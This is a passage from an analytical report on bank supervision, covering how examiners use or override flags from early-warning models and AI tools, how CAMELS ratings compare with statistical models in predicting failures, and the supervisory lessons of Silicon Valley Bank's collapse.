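The strongest reason to let examiners depart from a score is that some problems appear in a bank's management before they affect its numbers. A bank with a passive board and a reckless strategy can report excellent profits while markets are rising. Balan and colleagues argue that nearly all problems at banks begin with management. They point to the banking turmoil of March 2023, when banks that met their capital and liquidity requirements still faced a crisis of confidence.

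A score based on past financial data tends to pick up such problems late. An examiner may notice them much earlier by talking to directors or reading an internal audit report. If the rules gave her no way to act on what she learned, an on-site examination would lose much of its value.

However, the evidence comes mostly from banks that got into trouble, and investigators can usually find weak governance when they look back at a failed bank. To know how useful weak governance is as a warning sign, they would also need to count the banks with similar weaknesses that survived. Balan and colleagues relied on public documents, investigations of the 2023 turmoil and interviews with senior supervisors, none of which provides that count. Examiners with more discretion might catch more troubled banks, but they could also raise many more false alarms.

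The 2023 turmoil also showed that discretion isn't enough. Reports on the episode criticised supervisors for acting too slowly. Balan and colleagues list possible obstacles to early action, including unclear procedures, limited expertise and leaders unwilling to accept the risks of relying on judgement. An authority that wants examiners to use their discretion has to tolerate some wrong decisions.

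Balan and colleagues' support for judgement is not independent of Dahlgren and colleagues' assessment, because Restoy co-wrote both publications and Monica Balan was one of the ECB staff who supported the 2023 expert group. Their agreement therefore adds less weight than agreement between two separate groups would.

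## Do examiners follow the flags, ignore them or override them?

The rules set how far examiners may depart from a tool's output, but they don't show what examiners do. Most of the published evidence comes from authorities describing their own staff, and these accounts describe avoidance of tools more often than excessive trust in them. The main surveys and studies of suptech don't count the flags that examiners accepted, dismissed or overrode, though audit or inspector-general reports may. None of those surveys and studies is an experiment with examiners, and the closest experiments involve bank staff, fraud analysts and anti-money-laundering analysts.

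### What authorities report about their staff

One authority's examiners were slow to adopt a drafting tool that was meant to take over only steps that need no judgement. Prenio doesn't say whether they lacked confidence in the tool because they had found mistakes in its drafts or because they had never really tried it. Usage statistics would look the same in both cases, but only examiners who had found mistakes would have a good reason to avoid the tool.

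Prenio expects confidence to matter most for tools that look for problems at banks, because their output "may be seen as questioning supervisors' judgment or competence". Suppose an examiner rates the office lender's credit risk as low, and a week later a tool flags its loans. She might dismiss the flag to defend her rating, or accept it against her better judgement because ignoring a flag that later proved right would look worse than following one that proved wrong. Prenio discusses only the first kind of reaction.

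Authorities try to persuade staff to use new tools. Almost all respondents to Prenio's 2024 survey train examiners when they introduce a tool, and most run information campaigns. Some regularly circulate the tool's findings to raise interest. This suggests examiners don't adopt tools eagerly, although any large organisation might do the same for new software.

In the 2025 survey on generative AI, authorities also named user acceptance as a main challenge. Prenio links acceptance to accuracy and to explanations, because supervisors have to give a clear rationale for their decisions. An examiner who rejects a tool because its output can't be explained may be exercising good judgement.

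These publications discuss over-reliance mainly as a future risk. *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank survey of 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies, warns that using AI as a substitute for supervisory judgement could make supervision less effective. Several of the authorities said that supervisors should keep the final say. But most had barely begun to use AI for core supervisory tasks, and none of the 17 in Africa had started, so their staff had had little chance to become over-reliant.

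Regulators also seem less worried about this than the firms they regulate. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's 2026 survey, 42% of regulators named loss of human oversight as a top risk of AI in finance, compared with 55% of industry respondents. The question covered the whole financial sector, so the answers don't show what regulators think about their own examiners. The survey also found that 63% of regulators had difficulty measuring the value of AI. An authority that has difficulty measuring how much a tool helps will probably also struggle to tell whether its staff trust the tool too much.

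These reports probably understate over-reliance. An authority that tracks usage will soon notice if examiners aren't opening a tool. But if examiners open it every day and accept whatever it shows, the authority will see only high usage, which is the most common measure of success.

### Early warnings in Brazil

Brazil's central bank has a much fuller record of what happens after an alert. Since the end of 2010, its software has compared each institution's figures with its own past results and with those of similar institutions, and checked its reports for inconsistencies. When the software raises an alert, analysts in a monitoring unit describe the concern and notify a supervisory department. Supervisors there gather more information and decide how to respond, with anything from an email to an on-site visit.

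Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, studied 1,285 banks and other lenders under this system. Between 2010 and 2022, 204 of them (16%) had at least one recorded case. Of these, 174 had one case, 25 had two and five had three or more, for a total of at least 239 cases, or roughly 20 a year.

This seems a small number for software that continuously monitors more than a thousand institutions. The software may raise few alerts, or staff may discard many of them. Degryse and colleagues study the supervisory actions that resulted from alerts, but not the alerts that led to no action, so their figures don't show what share of alerts supervisors followed.

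Banks did respond to these cases. Over the next two years, the lenders involved reported about 20% more non-performing loans and loan-loss provisions than comparable lenders. Very few of the cases concerned loan portfolios, so the increase doesn't show that the alerts were right. Banks probably became more careful about reporting bad loans because they knew supervisors were watching, and a false alarm could have the same effect.

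The effect was stronger when experienced supervisors handled the case. Degryse and colleagues assume that these supervisors are better at interpreting and explaining a concern. If so, the value of an alert depends partly on who receives it. Another possible explanation is that the central bank gives its most experienced staff the most serious cases.

### American ratings compared with a formula

*Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) measured how far US examiners' CAMELS ratings differ from those predicted from a bank's observable characteristics. It used banks that regularly change examiners, which together hold about 32% of the sector's assets. Because no examiner should systematically get the worse banks, consistent differences between examiners' ratings reflect the examiners themselves.

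In simulations, a healthy bank that would otherwise have received a rating of 2 had a 4.2% chance of a 3 or worse, and a 5% chance of a 1, simply because of which examiner it got. Examiners also gave about half of the weight in the overall rating to management, the part that models based on financial ratios measure least well.

Examiners who copied their ratings from a model would not differ like this. But Agarwal and colleagues calculated the predicted ratings themselves and examiners never saw them, so an examiner whose rating differed from the prediction wasn't overriding it. The ratings could also look independent even if the Federal Reserve's planning tools had influenced which loan files examiners read.

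### Bank staff choosing borrowers with AI advice

The largest relevant experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023, half from banking and half from human resources.

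The banking participants chose one loan applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants came from 528 members of the public who had earlier played a game in which each received a small sum, tripled it through an investment and decided how much to pay back. The researchers paid each banking participant according to what one of their chosen applicants had returned, which gave them a financial reason to choose well.

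The researchers assigned participants to three groups of similar size. The first chose without help, the second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third received them from a "generic" AI that considered both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

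Participants were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI, and human oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences.

The Commission's summaries give different impressions of this result. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while the EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow a system whether or not its developers had designed it to be fair. Both can be true, because if each AI had changed only one choice in ten, participants would have ignored most of the advice and still followed both systems equally.

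The warning made little difference, which gives some reason to doubt that examiners will be more careful with a model if they know it hasn't been validated. However, the generic AI was also the better predictor. In the researchers' tests, its banking version classified 92% of applicants correctly, compared with 85% for the fair version. Participants earned more by choosing applicants who repaid, so they had a financial reason to follow it despite the warning. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people respond to a warning that a tool is inaccurate, which matters more for examiners.

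The task was also much simpler than an examination. Participants saw six characteristics of each applicant and made 12 choices in one session, with no colleagues to consult. An examiner may work on one bank for months, can ask for more documents and has to defend her conclusions to reviewers. This should make it easier to catch a wrong flag, but she also has many more documents that she could skip because a flag is missing. The participants' request for clearer guidance on when to override seems more likely to apply to examiners, since an examiner with wide discretion may be just as unsure when to use it.

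### Loan managers who work alongside a scorecard

Banks could provide the kind of record that is missing for supervisors. In *Managers versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) tested whether machine learning could replicate managers' risk ratings of commercial loans at a large US bank. Banks typically also rate such loans with an algorithmic scorecard, so comparing the two ratings would show how often managers disagree with the scorecard.

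If a manager's rating of a loan differs from a scorecard's, the two ratings alone don't show which is right. The manager might know something the scorecard left out, or might simply want to approve the loan. A supervisory authority that kept both the tool's output and the examiner's conclusion would have the same problem, but it would at least know how often they differed.

### Analysts who review alerts

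Fraud analysts do work that is closer to an examiner's, because they decide whether a flagged case deserves further attention. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), professional analysts reviewed real online purchases with the help of a model's predictions and explanations. The researchers had modified an earlier experiment to better match the analysts' normal work, and reached very different conclusions about how useful the model's output was. If a modest change in the set-up can change the conclusions for the same kind of analyst, results from fraud detection may not hold for bank supervision.

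In interviews, analysts described using the same tool in different ways. One said the explanations could point to data worth a closer look, but considered them carefully only if they consistently matched prior experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked much faster without them. A third read and double-checked the explanations, but expected to speed up as trust grew. This analyst was the most careful of the three, but might check less later. Average usage figures would hide these differences.

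Anti-money-laundering teams have also tried AI that explains its alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that three full-time analysts used such a system on live alerts for a month. The share of alerts worth pursuing rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%. The analysts said the written explanations made alerts easier to sort and drew their attention to warning signs they might not normally monitor.

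This looks like a large improvement, but how much it shows depends on who decided which alerts were worth pursuing. If the analysts decided after reading the explanations, the figure could have risen because the alerts were better, because the explanations were persuasive, or both. Separating these effects would require an independent team to review the same alerts without the explanations.

Studies of explanations often measure whether users like them. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals preferred explanations of suspicious cryptocurrency activity that traced a path through the transactions over lists of the features behind a flag. An examiner would probably also prefer a coherent story to a list of ratios, but such a story can make a wrong flag harder to reject.

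*AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, a master's thesis by Bagashvili (2025), set out to compare AI-assisted and manual work among 52 employees of a Georgian bank. It measured speed, accuracy, satisfaction and confidence on tasks such as tracing a company's owners. These measures can show whether a tool helps on average, but not what staff do when it is wrong.

### Resistance or growing reliance

One reading of this evidence is that experienced professionals resist tools. Support for this reading includes the slow uptake of the drafting tool, the survey answers about user acceptance and the analyst who stopped reading explanations. If so, authorities should worry mainly about examiners ignoring good flags.

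The other reading is that reliance grows once a tool becomes part of the daily workflow. Many authorities already have critical tools, but this is weak evidence because examiners don't necessarily trust a critical tool. They may well trust one they helped to build, such as the risk rating system that one authority's examiners helped to calibrate.

Tools that examiners distrust tend to fall out of use, so those that remain are the ones examiners trusted more from the start. Because of this selection effect, a survey of established tools could find high reliance even if no examiner had become more trusting over time.

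Reliance on a tool's recommendations doesn't always grow with time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Judges decide cases alone and have more independence than examiners, so the same may not happen in bank supervision.

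Both readings can be true of the same examiner. She sees the false alarms but few of the missed cases, so she could easily become sceptical of flags while still treating an unflagged bank as safe. Asking her in a survey whether she trusts the tool would not reveal this.

Current evidence supports resistance more than growing reliance when tools are new and optional, because authorities have reported examiners resisting them. Growing reliance is plausible for tools that determine what examiners look at, but none of these studies followed examiners long enough to measure it.

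### A study that could settle the question

To judge how well an examiner uses a tool, researchers need to know whether the bank had a problem, what the examiner thought before seeing the tool's output, and what she concluded afterwards. When the FDIC tested SCOR, it had no record of what case managers thought beforehand.

A count of overrides isn't enough. Suppose two examiners each judge 100 files before seeing the tool's results. Each agrees with the tool on 80 files and disagrees on 20. The tool is right about 12 of those 20 and the examiner about eight. Both examiners change their minds ten times, but not on the same files:

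| Result for the 20 disputed files | Examiner A | Examiner B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the tool was right (12 files) | 8 | 6 |
| Switched when the tool was wrong (8 files) | 2 | 4 |
| Kept her own view | 10 | 10 |
| Correct final judgements | 14 | 10 |

Each examiner overrode the tool on 10 of the 100 files and ended up agreeing with it on the other 90. But Examiner A could often tell when the tool was wrong, while Examiner B switched to the tool's result half the time whether it was right or not. Examiner B would have done better by accepting every result, with 12 correct judgements.

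The study could use files from past examinations where later events or a thorough inspection revealed the bank's true condition. Researchers would remove the tool's flag from some banks with serious problems and add one to some sound banks. These errors should be about as common as the tool's normal mistakes, because examiners would soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong half the time.

Asking for a judgement before showing the flag could change the result, since examiners who have committed themselves to a view may think harder or defend it more stubbornly. The researchers should therefore assign examiners at random to three groups:

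- **No tool:** Examiners judge the files without any flags.
- **Judgement first:** Examiners record a view, see the tool's output and then record a final view.
- **Tool from the start:** Examiners see the output when they open the file, as they would in ordinary work.

Suppose examiners without the tool find 50% of the problems in the files whose flags the researchers removed, while those who see the tool from the start find 35%. The 15-point difference would be a direct estimate of the share of problems examiners overlook because the flag is missing. The judgement-first group would show how often examiners abandon a correct view for a wrong flag and how often they reject a correct flag.

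With 60 examiners per group and four such files per examiner, the margin of error for that difference would be about 10 points, allowing for some similarity among each examiner's answers. With 20 examiners per group, it would be about 17 points, too wide to distinguish a 15-point effect from chance. Only a large authority, or several smaller ones together, could run the study.

The study would also have to last at least six months to show whether reliance grows. Among the examiners who see the tool from the start, researchers could make it optional for some and build it into the workflow for others, who would have to respond to each flag before closing a file. If resistance is the main problem, examiners with the optional tool would seldom open it, and both groups would keep rejecting correct flags. If building the tool into the workflow makes examiners more reliant on it, the second group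 would miss more and more unflagged problems. Early reliance that later faded would resemble the pattern among the Kentucky judges.

An experiment should put each file through the usual team discussion and review, and record the conclusion at every stage. One examiner might miss a problem that a colleague catches the next day, so testing examiners alone could exaggerate the danger. The records could also show that colleagues who have all seen the same output reinforce each other's mistakes.

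Planting errors in live supervision would be hard to justify, because a real bank's problem might go unnoticed. Old or invented files are safer, but examiners may take extra care if they recognise a test. The authority could ask staff to agree in advance to occasional test files and mix these with their normal work, while a separate team keeps test results from affecting any real bank. Invented files would also let several authorities use the same material without sharing confidential information.

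## Are examiners or models better at spotting a failing bank?

In US data since 2000, examiners' ratings were slightly better than financial ratios at identifying banks that would fail within a year, but simple formulas based on banks' public accounts did better over two years or more. Combining the two usually worked better than using either alone.

These results don't compare models with unaided examiners. US authorities ran early-warning models throughout this period, so an examiner's rating may already reflect a flag. Nobody knows how well the same examiners would have done without the flags.

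### How long a rating stays useful

An examination rating describes a bank's condition on one date, while a model can produce a new estimate every time the bank files a report. *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995) measured how soon this difference matters. It compared how well CAMEL ratings (now CAMELS) and an off-site model based on public accounting data separated banks that later failed from those that survived.

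The ratings began to lose their value after two quarters, and the model was usually the better guide to banks that had gone longer than that without an examination. According to the summary in *Financial Industry Studies*, the Dallas Fed journal that published the article, the model's advantage came from updating its estimate for every bank each quarter. Cole and Gunther recommended off-site models as a complement to examinations, and returned to the comparison in a journal article, *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998).

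By this measure, ratings are often out of date. A bank's rating is more than two quarters old half of the time if it is examined every 12 months, and two thirds of the time if it is examined every 18 months. If examiners gave the office lender from the first section a 2 in January, and by October a model puts it among the riskiest banks in its class, the model's estimate should probably count for more because it uses two or three quarterly reports that didn't exist in January.

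### One year ahead and five years ahead

A more recent paper, *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), uses confidential records of more than 200,000 US bank examinations between 2000 and 2023, a period in which about 550 of roughly 10,000 banks failed. They predicted failures from CAMELS ratings, from ratios in the banks' Call Reports, and from both together, using only data available at the time of each forecast.

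The table shows their results as AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen bank that will fail than to a randomly chosen bank that won't. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

| Time until failure | CAMELS rating | Earnings and funding | Loan growth | All the ratios | Ratios and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.960 | 0.933 | 0.722 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
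| 2–3 years | 0.762 | 0.808 | 0.671 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| 4–5 years | 0.656 | 0.723 | 0.738 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

Examiners are hard to outperform when a bank is close to failing. In the last year before failure, 87% of failed banks' ratings were a 4 or a 5, and only 7% were a 1 or a 2. But over the last five years before failure, 52% were a 1 or a 2. In slides for *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) conclude that ratings are "reactive, rather than proactive".

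The one-year result seems to conflict with Cole and Gunther's, since many of these ratings must have been more than two quarters old. One possible explanation is that examiners visit failing banks more often. In a bank's last year, the median gap between examinations was 145 days, so its rating was usually fairly recent.

Stale ratings don't explain the weaker results at longer horizons, however. When Correia and colleagues looked only at the dates of examinations, new ratings still predicted failures several years away less accurately than the ratios did, and the gap was much the same.

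Rapid loan growth accounted for much of what the ratings missed. Banks whose loans had grown fastest over three years were the most likely to fail in the next five years, but their ratings were only slightly worse than those of other banks. Between 2000 and 2007, when credit grew unusually fast, the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed historically low.

Correia and colleagues suggest two explanations. Supervisors may have underestimated the danger, as investors often do, or they may have seen it and hesitated, because stopping a profitable bank from growing is costly and unpopular if the bank turns out to be sound. A model could help with the first problem, but it is much less clear that it could help with the second.

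### Why a combination works better

AUC is a poor guide to how many flags are wrong. Using ratings alone, Correia and colleagues could identify close to 90% of the failures in the coming year while wrongly flagging about 5% of the other cases. But only 0.29% of their quarterly observations were followed by a failure within a year, so there would be about 19 false alarms for every correct flag.

Ratings and ratios together do much better on this measure than either alone. If an authority flagged only the highest scores, with the threshold set to catch 10% of the failures in the coming year, about 28% of its flags would be right using ratings, about 30% using ratios, and 50% using both.

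This improvement is possible because the combined model can give a ratio different weight depending on the bank's rating. Low earnings at a bank rated 2 may reflect one bad year, while the same earnings at a bank rated 4 are more worrying. An examiner can reason the same way, but the test measured only how much a formula gained from combining ratings and ratios. An examiner who sees both might give one too much weight.

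Even the combined model has little practical use as a warning four to five years ahead. At the same 10% level, only 2.4% of its flags would be right, compared with 1.8% for ratings. An authority could use the flags to decide which growing banks to look at more closely, but it could hardly restrict every flagged bank.

### How far the numbers depend on examiners

The comparison overstates examiners' predictive skill in one respect. Modern bank failures usually follow a decision by supervisors to close the bank, so a rating of 5 partly predicts what the supervisors themselves will do. The comparison can also understate examiners' skill, because if they give a bank a 4 and make it raise enough capital to survive, the rating counts as a false alarm.

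The ratios aren't independent of examiners either. Banks often correct their Call Reports after an examination, usually by reporting larger losses. These revisions can explain up to half of the decline in a failing bank's capital ratio over its last five years. In a revised version of the paper, Correia and colleagues emphasise that supervision partly produces the "hard information" behind decisions to close banks.

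Correia and colleagues repeated the test with the reports as banks first filed them, before any corrections. The AUC for earnings and funding at one year fell only from 0.933 to 0.929, which suggests that the model doesn't need the corrections themselves. But the banks filed those first versions knowing that examiners would check them. If an authority replaced many of its visits with a model, banks might report less honestly and the model might predict less accurately.

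Some evidence suggests that banks' accounts can reveal trouble even under much lighter supervision. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) studied most US commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and found that simple figures from public accounts made failures highly predictable. In their earlier work, the AUC was about 0.86 for the period before federal deposit insurance and 0.95 for the modern period. Better reporting could explain some of the difference, but banks and the ways they fail have also changed.

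### What examiners add

If examiners only repeated what was in the accounts, a model could do the same work more cheaply. But *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeYoung, Flannery, Lang and Sorescu found in 2001 that supervisory ratings contained information that market prices did not immediately reflect. Examiners had therefore learned something that investors did not yet know or had not yet acted on. An authority that relied on a model of public data and market prices would have had to wait for that information.

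Beyhaghi and colleagues studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 2005 and 2023. They built a model to predict each company's rating and treated the difference between the actual and predicted ratings as the examiner's contribution. The model explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings.

The model's inputs included the company's previous ratings, which came from examiners who had seen confidential files, so the result doesn't mean that a model could do 70–80% of an examiner's job. A model limited to public data would probably explain less.

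The remaining differences between examiners' ratings and the prediction were larger when examiners worked on site, by 0.027 of a rating grade, or 12% of the average difference. They were smaller, by 0.033 of a grade, when examiners were based 50 miles or more from the company. The effect of on-site work was concentrated among privately held companies, where outsiders have less information.

This is consistent with examiners using information they gathered in person. The effects are small, though, and a larger departure isn't necessarily more accurate. An examiner who works nearby may know a bank better, or may have become too friendly with its managers.

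Later outcomes give a mixed picture. When a rating was one grade tougher than predicted, the company's assets shrank by 5.9% and its capital ratio rose by 0.3–0.4 percentage points. This shows companies took the rating seriously, but they would probably have done so even if it was wrong. When a rating was unexpectedly lenient, the share of bad loans later rose by 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 1.3%. Either leniency encouraged the company to take more risk, or the model had been right to predict a worse rating.

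An unexpectedly lenient rating therefore seems worth a second look by the authority. A reviewer could ask what information the examiner based it on. A clear justification, such as a recent injection of capital, would be a good reason to depart from the model.

### The same bank with a different examiner

State and federal authorities take turns leading examinations of many state-chartered banks in the US. In 2014 Agarwal and colleagues used this rotation to compare the ratings each gave the same bank. Correia and colleagues summarise the result as federal examiners being systematically tougher.

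Whether and when a bank failed in the financial crisis depended partly on which examiner it happened to get. Correia and colleagues compared banks due for a federal examination early in the crisis with banks due for a state one. At the end of 2007 the two groups had almost identical ratings, averaging 1.58, and similar accounts. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, in a sample where 3.4% failed. Among the 116 banks that failed, it also brought closure forward by about 430 days, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about two months to more than two years.

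When banks failed under strict supervision, the deposit insurance fund's losses were about nine percentage points lower as a share of the bank's assets. But stricter supervision also reduced loan growth by almost six percentage points between 2008 and 2013. Some of those loans would only have kept failing borrowers afloat, though lending to businesses, which had lower default rates in the crisis, also fell.

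Individual examiners differ too, even within one authority. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that some Federal Reserve examiners were persistently tougher than the model predicted, and that their toughness at some banks helped predict their ratings of other banks. Average strictness peaked in 2014, after new post-crisis rules, and ratings became more lenient again before the bank failures of 2023.

Beyhaghi and colleagues describe this as leniency in good times and strictness after a crisis. But ratings were most lenient during the financial crisis itself, when the average was 0.28 of a grade better than predicted. Examiners may simply have been slower than the model to respond to falling profits and prices.

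An authority can use a model to show that a bank's rating depends on who examined it, because the model applies the same formula to every bank. But a model fitted to past ratings, such as SCOR, reflects examiners' habits, so it isn't a neutral standard. One trained on both state and federal ratings applies a standard somewhere between theirs, and one refitted every quarter would become more lenient as examiners did. A model trained on failures or losses depends less on examiners' habits, though supervisors also influence which banks fail.

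### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served mainly technology companies, failed in March 2023. Its failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *SVB's Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed's Watchdog Wants to Know Why*. Correia and colleagues give its CAMELS rating as 2, or "satisfactory". They found that failures of banks rated 1 or 2 are rare, so SVB is a poor guide to how examiners usually perform. It is more useful as a test of where supervision can break down, which can happen in three ways:

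- **Detection:** Supervisors don't notice a fact about the bank.
- **Judgement:** They have the fact but underestimate how serious it is.
- **Escalation:** They know the problem is serious but act too late or too gently.

SVB tripled its assets between 2019 and 2021, which no examiner could have overlooked, even without a model. Yet the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the Federal Reserve's approach to examining SVB "did not evolve with SVB's growth and increased complexity", as Bloomberg Law's *Fed Watchdog Faults Central Bank Officials on Oversight of SVB* (2023) reported. The Federal Reserve also failed to move SVB effectively into its programme for examining large banks. It misjudged how much scrutiny a fast-growing bank needed.

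SVB put much of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were still low. Its deposits came from a narrow group of customers, and many were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) lists all these concentrations among the causes of the failure. The Federal Reserve's own review (2023) found that supervisors "did not fully appreciate the extent of the vulnerabilities" as SVB grew, which again seems more a failure of judgement than of detection.

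The tools may have been partly to blame for supervisors missing the risk in deposits. Gopalan and Granja (2024), in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, found no link between US banks' heavy reliance on uninsured deposits and supervisory downgrades. Chicago Booth's *US bank regulators could have averted 9 billion in losses* adds that supervisors admitted after SVB's failure that their models didn't adequately capture the risk from unstable deposits. If the models gave this risk too little weight, a low risk score could have falsely reassured examiners. That would be a detection failure, although supervisors could still have asked who the depositors were.

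When interest rates rose in 2022, SVB's bonds lost value. The bank removed the hedges that would have limited its losses, and it had large unrealised losses on bonds it had classed as held to maturity. Supervisors failed to scrutinise the effect of rising rates on these investments, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog report finds flaws in Fed's supervision of SVB* (2023).

The accounting made such losses easy to underestimate. In a hypothetical example, a bank has equity worth 8% of its assets and holds 40% of its assets in bonds with a duration of five years. Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates:

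fall in value ≈ duration × rise in interest rates

If rates rise by three percentage points, the bonds lose about 15% of their value, or 6% of the bank's assets. That loss equals three quarters of the bank's equity. But if the bank says it will hold the bonds to maturity, its accounts still show equity of 8% of assets, and a model that uses reported equity and overdue loans would not flag the bank.

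Gopalan and Granja's results suggest that examiners often relied on how bonds were accounted for. They were more likely to downgrade a bank for losses on bonds classed as available for sale, which appear in reported equity, than for losses on bonds held to maturity. They also began to downgrade banks for interest rate risk only after rates had started to rise. US banks report the market value of both kinds of bonds every quarter, so examiners had the figures they needed. The main failure at this stage was therefore in examiners' judgement, and it extended well beyond SVB.

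By March 2023, supervisors knew about some of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's review found that they did not take sufficient steps to make the bank fix the vulnerabilities they identified. In his cover letter, Michael Barr, then the vice chair for supervision, wrote that supervisors had failed to take "forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve).

The two reviews differ on why supervisors were slow. In his letter, quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, Barr partly blames a shift in supervisory policy that reduced standards. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general is more critical of the supervisory staff and does not blame a less assertive culture. If Barr is right, examiners might have acted sooner under different leaders, but if the inspector general is right, better training and staffing might have helped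 more.

Both reviews were also written with hindsight. Other banks had large unrealised losses in 2022 and survived, and an authority that had forced all of them to act might have been accused of overreacting. Even so, the record shows that supervisors had access to most of the important facts about SVB but underestimated some and acted too gently on others, so a lack of data does not explain their failure.

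### Governance or numbers?

Hernández de Cos (2026), head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), says in *The quest for supervisory effectiveness* that the root causes of the 2023 bank failures were "mainly qualitative weaknesses", meaning poor governance, weak risk management and unsustainable business models. He drew partly on the 2025 paper by Balan and colleagues, so the two sources aren't independent.

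SVB fits this description. The inspector general found that its managers pursued growth without the controls to handle it. They also chose to remove hedges as rates rose. An examiner who questioned the board about its plans for higher rates could have found the weakness before the bonds lost any value.

But a problem that begins with bad management can still be easy to measure. Although a model could not have judged SVB's board, simple arithmetic could have shown how a rise in interest rates would affect the bank's bonds. The Federal Reserve OIG seems to take a similar view, as it recommended guidance requiring examiners to assess both forward-looking risks and relevant financial indicators.

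Strong profits can hide bad management. Hernández de Cos adds that this can raise a bank's rating and so delay action, and that tangible evidence of poor governance is hard to produce. Supervisors who fear a legal challenge often begin with informal warnings, which a bank can treat as suggestions.

### Could a better model have made supervisors act?

A better model might have helped even if supervisors already had the facts. Managers can easily dispute an examiner's judgment that the board is weak. If she can show that a rise of three percentage points in interest rates would wipe out most of the bank's equity, they have to explain why the figure is wrong. Her own superiors would also find it harder to justify waiting.

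There is good evidence that supervisors respond to bad numbers. Correia and colleagues found that examinations became more than twice as frequent before a failure. More than 80% of the banks that failed had faced a public enforcement action, compared with 35% of those that survived. Gopalan and Granja report that banks downgraded in 2022 later reduced their exposure to interest rates. If a model had led to those downgrades a year earlier, the banks would have had more time to do so.

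Automatic triggers have a less encouraging record. A US law known as Prompt Corrective Action lets supervisors take increasingly drastic measures as a bank's capital falls below set thresholds. Only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 were subject to it before failing. Capital usually fell too late, leaving supervisors only months to act. In the year before failure, only about 20% of failing banks, on average, were in the lowest capital category.

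A trigger based on an earlier signal would leave more time to act but cause many more false alarms. Nearly all of its flags would be wrong, as the four-to-five-year results show. An examiner reluctant to confront a profitable bank could cite that record, often rightly.

A measure of bond losses would have been a better trigger for SVB because it relied on arithmetic rather than a long-range forecast and could have flagged the problem months before the bank failed. The bank could still have argued that its bonds would be repaid in full at maturity. That argument is reasonable if depositors leave their money in the bank, so the examiner would have needed to consider the losses and the uninsured deposits together, which takes either judgement or a model designed to combine them.

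A better model would therefore probably have helped most in 2022, when supervisors underestimated the losses, and less once they had identified weaknesses but failed to insist on repairs. Hernández de Cos reports that reviews of the 2023 failures found consistent delays "even when early warning signs were present". One more warning might have prompted supervisors to act, but they could also have set it aside like the others.

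His proposals are mostly about what supervisors do after a warning. He wants ratings to lead to timely action, and clear steps for escalation when a bank doesn't fix a problem. Like Dahlgren and colleagues, he wants authorities to decide in advance which risks they will accept. *Acting under uncertainty* (Balan and Zamil, 2026) proposes a formal framework for this, covering the dangers of acting needlessly and of not acting.

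## How could reliance on flags leave problems unseen?

Examiners who rely on flags can find more troubled banks than they would on their own and still miss most cases of one kind. Five things could cause this. A risk may be too new to appear in a model's data, or the cases a model missed may never be added to its data. Banks may adjust their reports to avoid a flag. Several authorities may buy the same product and share its weakness. And the examiners who could have found the problem without a flag may have left or fallen out of practice.

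Authorities and researchers have observed parts of this in bank supervision. The last step, in which an examiner overlooks a problem because no flag appeared, is an inference in all five cases.

### What happens when examiners check less

The harm from a missing flag depends on how closely examiners look at unflagged banks. Some more invented numbers can illustrate this for the 40 troubled banks in the early-warning example.

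Suppose an examiner working alone finds the problem at 60% of troubled banks, or 24 of the 40. With the tool, she studies the flagged banks and confirms 90% of the correct flags. She gives the other banks only a quick look and finds 10% of the problems there. The number she finds is:

problems found = N × [c × a + (1 − c) × v]

- N is the number of troubled banks, here 40.
- c is the share of them that the model flags.
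- a is the share of correct flags that the examiner confirms, here 90%.
- v is the share of unflagged problems that she finds anyway, here 10%.

If the model flags 80% of the troubled banks, she confirms 28.8 of the 32 flagged ones and finds 0.8 of the other eight, for a total of 29.6. If the banks have a new kind of problem and the model flags only 40% of them, the total falls to 16.8. The table also shows what happens if she keeps checking unflagged banks as carefully as she did before the tool arrived.

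| | Examiner alone | With the tool, finding 10% of unflagged problems | With the tool, finding 60% of unflagged problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar problem (model catches 80%) | 24 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
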